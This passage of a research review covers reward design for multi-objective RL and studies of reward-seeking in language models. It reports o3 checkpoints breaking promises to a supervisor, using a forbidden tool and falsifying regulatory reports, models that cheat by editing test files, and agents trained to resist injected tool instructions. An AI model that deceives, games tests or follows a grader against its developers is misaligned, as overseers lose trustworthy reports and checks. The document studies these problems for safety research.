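| GDPO with SAW | 1.03 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.92 |
| GRPO with a gate | 1.06 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| GDPO with a gate | 2.07 | 0.11 | −1.82 |

GDPO ranks the correct but long answer lowest of the three, and GRPO and CorrGRPO rank it no higher than a wrong one. The changing weights and the gates both rank it above the wrong answers.

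Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. They set a much stricter length limit than Liu and colleagues did. Their brevity reward began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached 0 at 2,048.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Average over four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 8.3% | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 42.6% | 487 |
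| GDPO with SAW | 25.6% | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 49.9% | 856 |

Changing the weights clearly helped compared with GDPO, but the gap between the two best methods is about as large as the spread between runs. The GRPO result is not fully comparable because that run's reward had extra terms. Even with the best method, the model lost more than 40% of its original accuracy on AIME, which is not visible in the average over four benchmarks. Neither these tests nor those by He and colleagues included a gated brevity reward, so it remains unclear whether changing the weights works better than using a gate.

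The results also conflict on whether GDPO improves on GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that it raised tool-calling accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter model from 39.2% to 40.9%. On a newer version of the same benchmark, He and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 35.6%, and that adding SAW raised it to 36.6%. In their runs, correctness levelled off within about 30 steps and the format reward rose only later, so a designer cannot assume that the format reward is easier to learn.

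In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for three of four model sizes, and CorrGRPO had the best average at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.5% of the benchmark problems when trained with CorrGRPO, against 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Yet CorrGRPO, like GRPO, gives the same advantage to all answers with the same total reward, which is the feature Liu and colleagues blame. The type of task may explain this result. A program has to have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests, so the rewards for these steps tend to rise together, whereas correctness and brevity often conflict.

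Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text that their tools return. They gave a reward of 1 for completing the task and another 1 for resisting the attack. On one test, a 3-billion-parameter agent's combined score rose from 60.1% with GRPO to 89.6% with CorrGRPO because the agent completed many more tasks. The share of successful attacks rose slightly, from 0% to 1.5%. On another test, attacks succeeded less often against all three models they trained.

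Shrinking the weight on mastered objectives is riskier when one of them is safety. With γ = 0.75, an objective at 99% of its maximum keeps only 3% of its original weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the model to preserve what it has mastered, and show that an update can work against a mastered objective when it conflicts with the others. The weight recovers only after the reward has fallen. A similar delay makes an adjustable penalty oscillate.

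These rules can also go wrong when a reward is faulty. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to 0 for a fixed 30% of answers, whatever their length, which made the model seem worse at keeping answers short than it was. In single runs, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points with their method, 2.3 with SAW and 5.9 with GDPO. It fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, which bases its scaling on the variance of each reward, erasing roughly all of that method's gain from training.

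## Whether training instils the objective or a habit of pleasing the grader

A language model can score well on correctness, safety and brevity because it has learned to pursue those objectives or to work out what its grader rewards. Either way, its answers are the same as long as the grader rewards what the designer intended. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They tested several versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a single training run, and the later versions were more inclined to do what they believed the grader rewarded.

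### What counts as reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. A "belief" is information the model absorbed in training and uses. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor after release. A model is not a reward-seeker if its habits happen to score well but it has no internal representation of a grader.

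Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency in particular situations. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation. It might also seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and their test does not distinguish these motives.

A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is trying to please a grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 versions reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

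Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models can recognise the test. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style users preferred.

### Training two copies on opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues instead put the information into the model through further training:

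1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the descriptions into about 4,600 documents for each authority, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
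4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents described only what each authority preferred. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the tested model could have imitated those models.

The opposing authority is essential because, without it, a model may assume that the authorities agree. In early experiments with one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

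Most of the experiments used three choices of Python style that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The authorities were OpenAI's automated grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. If f is one of the styles, the basic measure is

rate of f when the grader rewards f and the other authority opposes it − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

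A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually converted both rates to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], before subtracting, which keeps the difference from looking small just because a rate is near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority in every case. For example, when the grader and users had conflicting preferences, the version trained to please the grader shifted by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

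Results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On three other kinds of coding task, it sided slightly with the grader against users. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that this version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the others. It still favoured users more than the original model did. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for determining which authority most influences a single version.

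### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions of preference.

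Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late training, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

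A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
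|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. It had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so these figures do not mean that the documents made it dishonest. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. After reading those, the model usually kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

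In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. They found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

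### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a fault in the reward. It doesn't necessarily involve reward-seeking, because a model could learn one trick without becoming more sensitive to graders in general.

Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's use of list comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three opposing authorities:

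| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models had learned something broader than that trick. The difference between them matched Redwood's impression during training that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking.

### How far the evidence goes

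The two copies of each checkpoint differ only in the documents they learned from, so comparing them gives causal evidence that changing a belief about the grader changed behaviour in these tests. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase is weaker, since the o3 results come from one run. The researchers considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that none accounted for the results.

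The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and the researchers don't know whether the results extend to long projects such as AI research. The list of authorities also left out some, such as OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, that might influence a model more than its grader does. The researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after the extra training, so it could have had unintended effects that they didn't notice.

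In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but did not find it. This suggests that such training does not always produce a measurable increase. But a null result is hard to interpret with this method, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the measurements became reliable. They warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

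### Whether reward becomes a goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training with rewards generally does not produce an agent that cares mainly about reward. In the policy gradient methods the essay discusses, reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If a person rewards a robot each time it puts trash in a bin, training strengthens the network's computations about trash, bins and arm movements, because those are active at the time. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already influencing the robot's actions.

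Turner accepts that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not devote their lives to maximising it.

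Turner also argues that an intelligent agent that values something other than reward would have a reason not to pursue reward for its own sake. A robot that cares about clearing away trash could foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button again and to stop clearing away trash, so pressing the button is a bad plan by its present values. Proofs that an algorithm finds the policy with the highest return do not refute this argument, because they assume the learner tries every action, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world.

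The o3 results do not refute this argument. Under Turner's test, an agent optimises reward if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The promise experiment did not offer that choice. A late o3 checkpoint might have acquired a general habit of doing what graders check for, without valuing reward itself or being inclined to take control of the reward system.

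A habit of pleasing the grader may still be harmful enough to matter to a designer. The late checkpoint followed the grader even when it believed the developers wanted the opposite, so good behaviour under a trusted grader does not guarantee good behaviour under a faulty one, or when no grader seems to be present.

The results also fit an exception that Turner described. An agent can most directly become focused on reward if it already makes some decisions with reward in mind, because training can then strengthen that tendency. A language model has read about exams, benchmarks and unit tests, so it starts with some concept of a grader, which a trash-collecting robot may lack. Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning begins with such a model. Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking in all of them, but each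 task-specific habit only in its own task.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of argument quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

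A simplified calculation, which is not the framework's own, shows how such pressure can arise. Let p be the share of a model's answers that have some trait. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + ηA, where η is the learning rate and A the answer's advantage. Advantages average zero, so the share changes by

Δp = η p(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀)

where A₁ is the average advantage of answers with the trait and A₀ that of answers without it. Suppose 1% of answers have the trait, 80% of those earn a reward of 1, and only 50% of the others do. With η = 0.1, one update raises the share from 1% to about 1.03%. The trait need not cause the success, as in Turner's example of the red object. If p is 0, the trait cannot spread at all.

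Under this rule, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by roughly the same factor at each update, here about 3%. This gives an advantage to any strategy that is reinforced in many places. Suppose a model can succeed either with a rule specific to one environment or with a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. It starts out using the specific rule 1,000 times as often. Every 100 updates in an environment double the odds of both methods relative to failure, and what the model learns about the general strategy carries over fully to other environments. With 2,000 updates in total, the outcome depends on how many environments share them:

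| Environments | Doublings of each specific rule | Doublings of the general strategy | General strategy compared with specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 262 to 1 |

The effect would be smaller in real training, because learning slows once most answers succeed and skills rarely carry over completely from one environment to another. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would stay 1,000 times rarer no matter how many environments there were.

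*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a different toy model, also found that variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line when both quantities were plotted on logarithmic scales. Multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor could therefore offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

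Training on more varied situations makes it harder for a model to succeed with a narrow proxy goal, such as running to the corner of a maze. But doing what the designer intends and doing what the grader rewards are both general strategies, so variety can favour either of them over narrow habits. Adding objectives has a similar effect, because a separate cost model for harm, or a gate on the reward for brevity, gives the model another judgement to learn to predict.

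The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose they earn the same reward in 98% of tasks, but in the other 2% the grader gives 1 to an answer the designer would reject and 0 to the intended one. The average reward differs by only 0.02, but with η = 0.1 and the same update rule, the odds of reward-seeking relative to the intended strategy still double about every 350 updates. Adding environments with unreliable graders could therefore do more harm than their small share of training suggests. Fixing those graders removes the pressure towards reward-seeking, but not necessarily any reward-seeking that is already present.

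The evidence for the prediction about variety is still indirect. Apollo Research tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Reward-seeking increased during o3's training, which is consistent with the prediction, but the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received, and the experiment did not vary the number of environments while holding computation fixed. Redwood's models became much more sensitive to the grader after training on coding tasks alone, so reward-seeking does not require training across many fields. Their grader accepted edited test files, which is a simpler explanation for the change than variety.

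### Training on cases or on reasons

When a reward-seeking model misbehaves in a test, training it on similar cases may teach it only what the grader rewards in those cases. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared narrow and broader training on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas carried over better. Although the model faced no dilemma of its own in this training, its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's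 constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

Turner's account offers a possible reason for the difference. A model can pass cases like those in the test by learning to recognise them and give the approved response, so training on them may strengthen little else. To give good advice, it must work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation, which also helps when it has to act for itself. This is a hypothesis, since better behaviour in new situations does not show which computations the training strengthened.

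Good results in separate audits also do not rule out reward-seeking, because a model may recognise an audit and infer what the auditors want. Applying the contrastive method to models trained on advice would test for reward-seeking more directly. If training had instilled the reasons, the models should stay honest even after learning that the grader rewards dishonesty.
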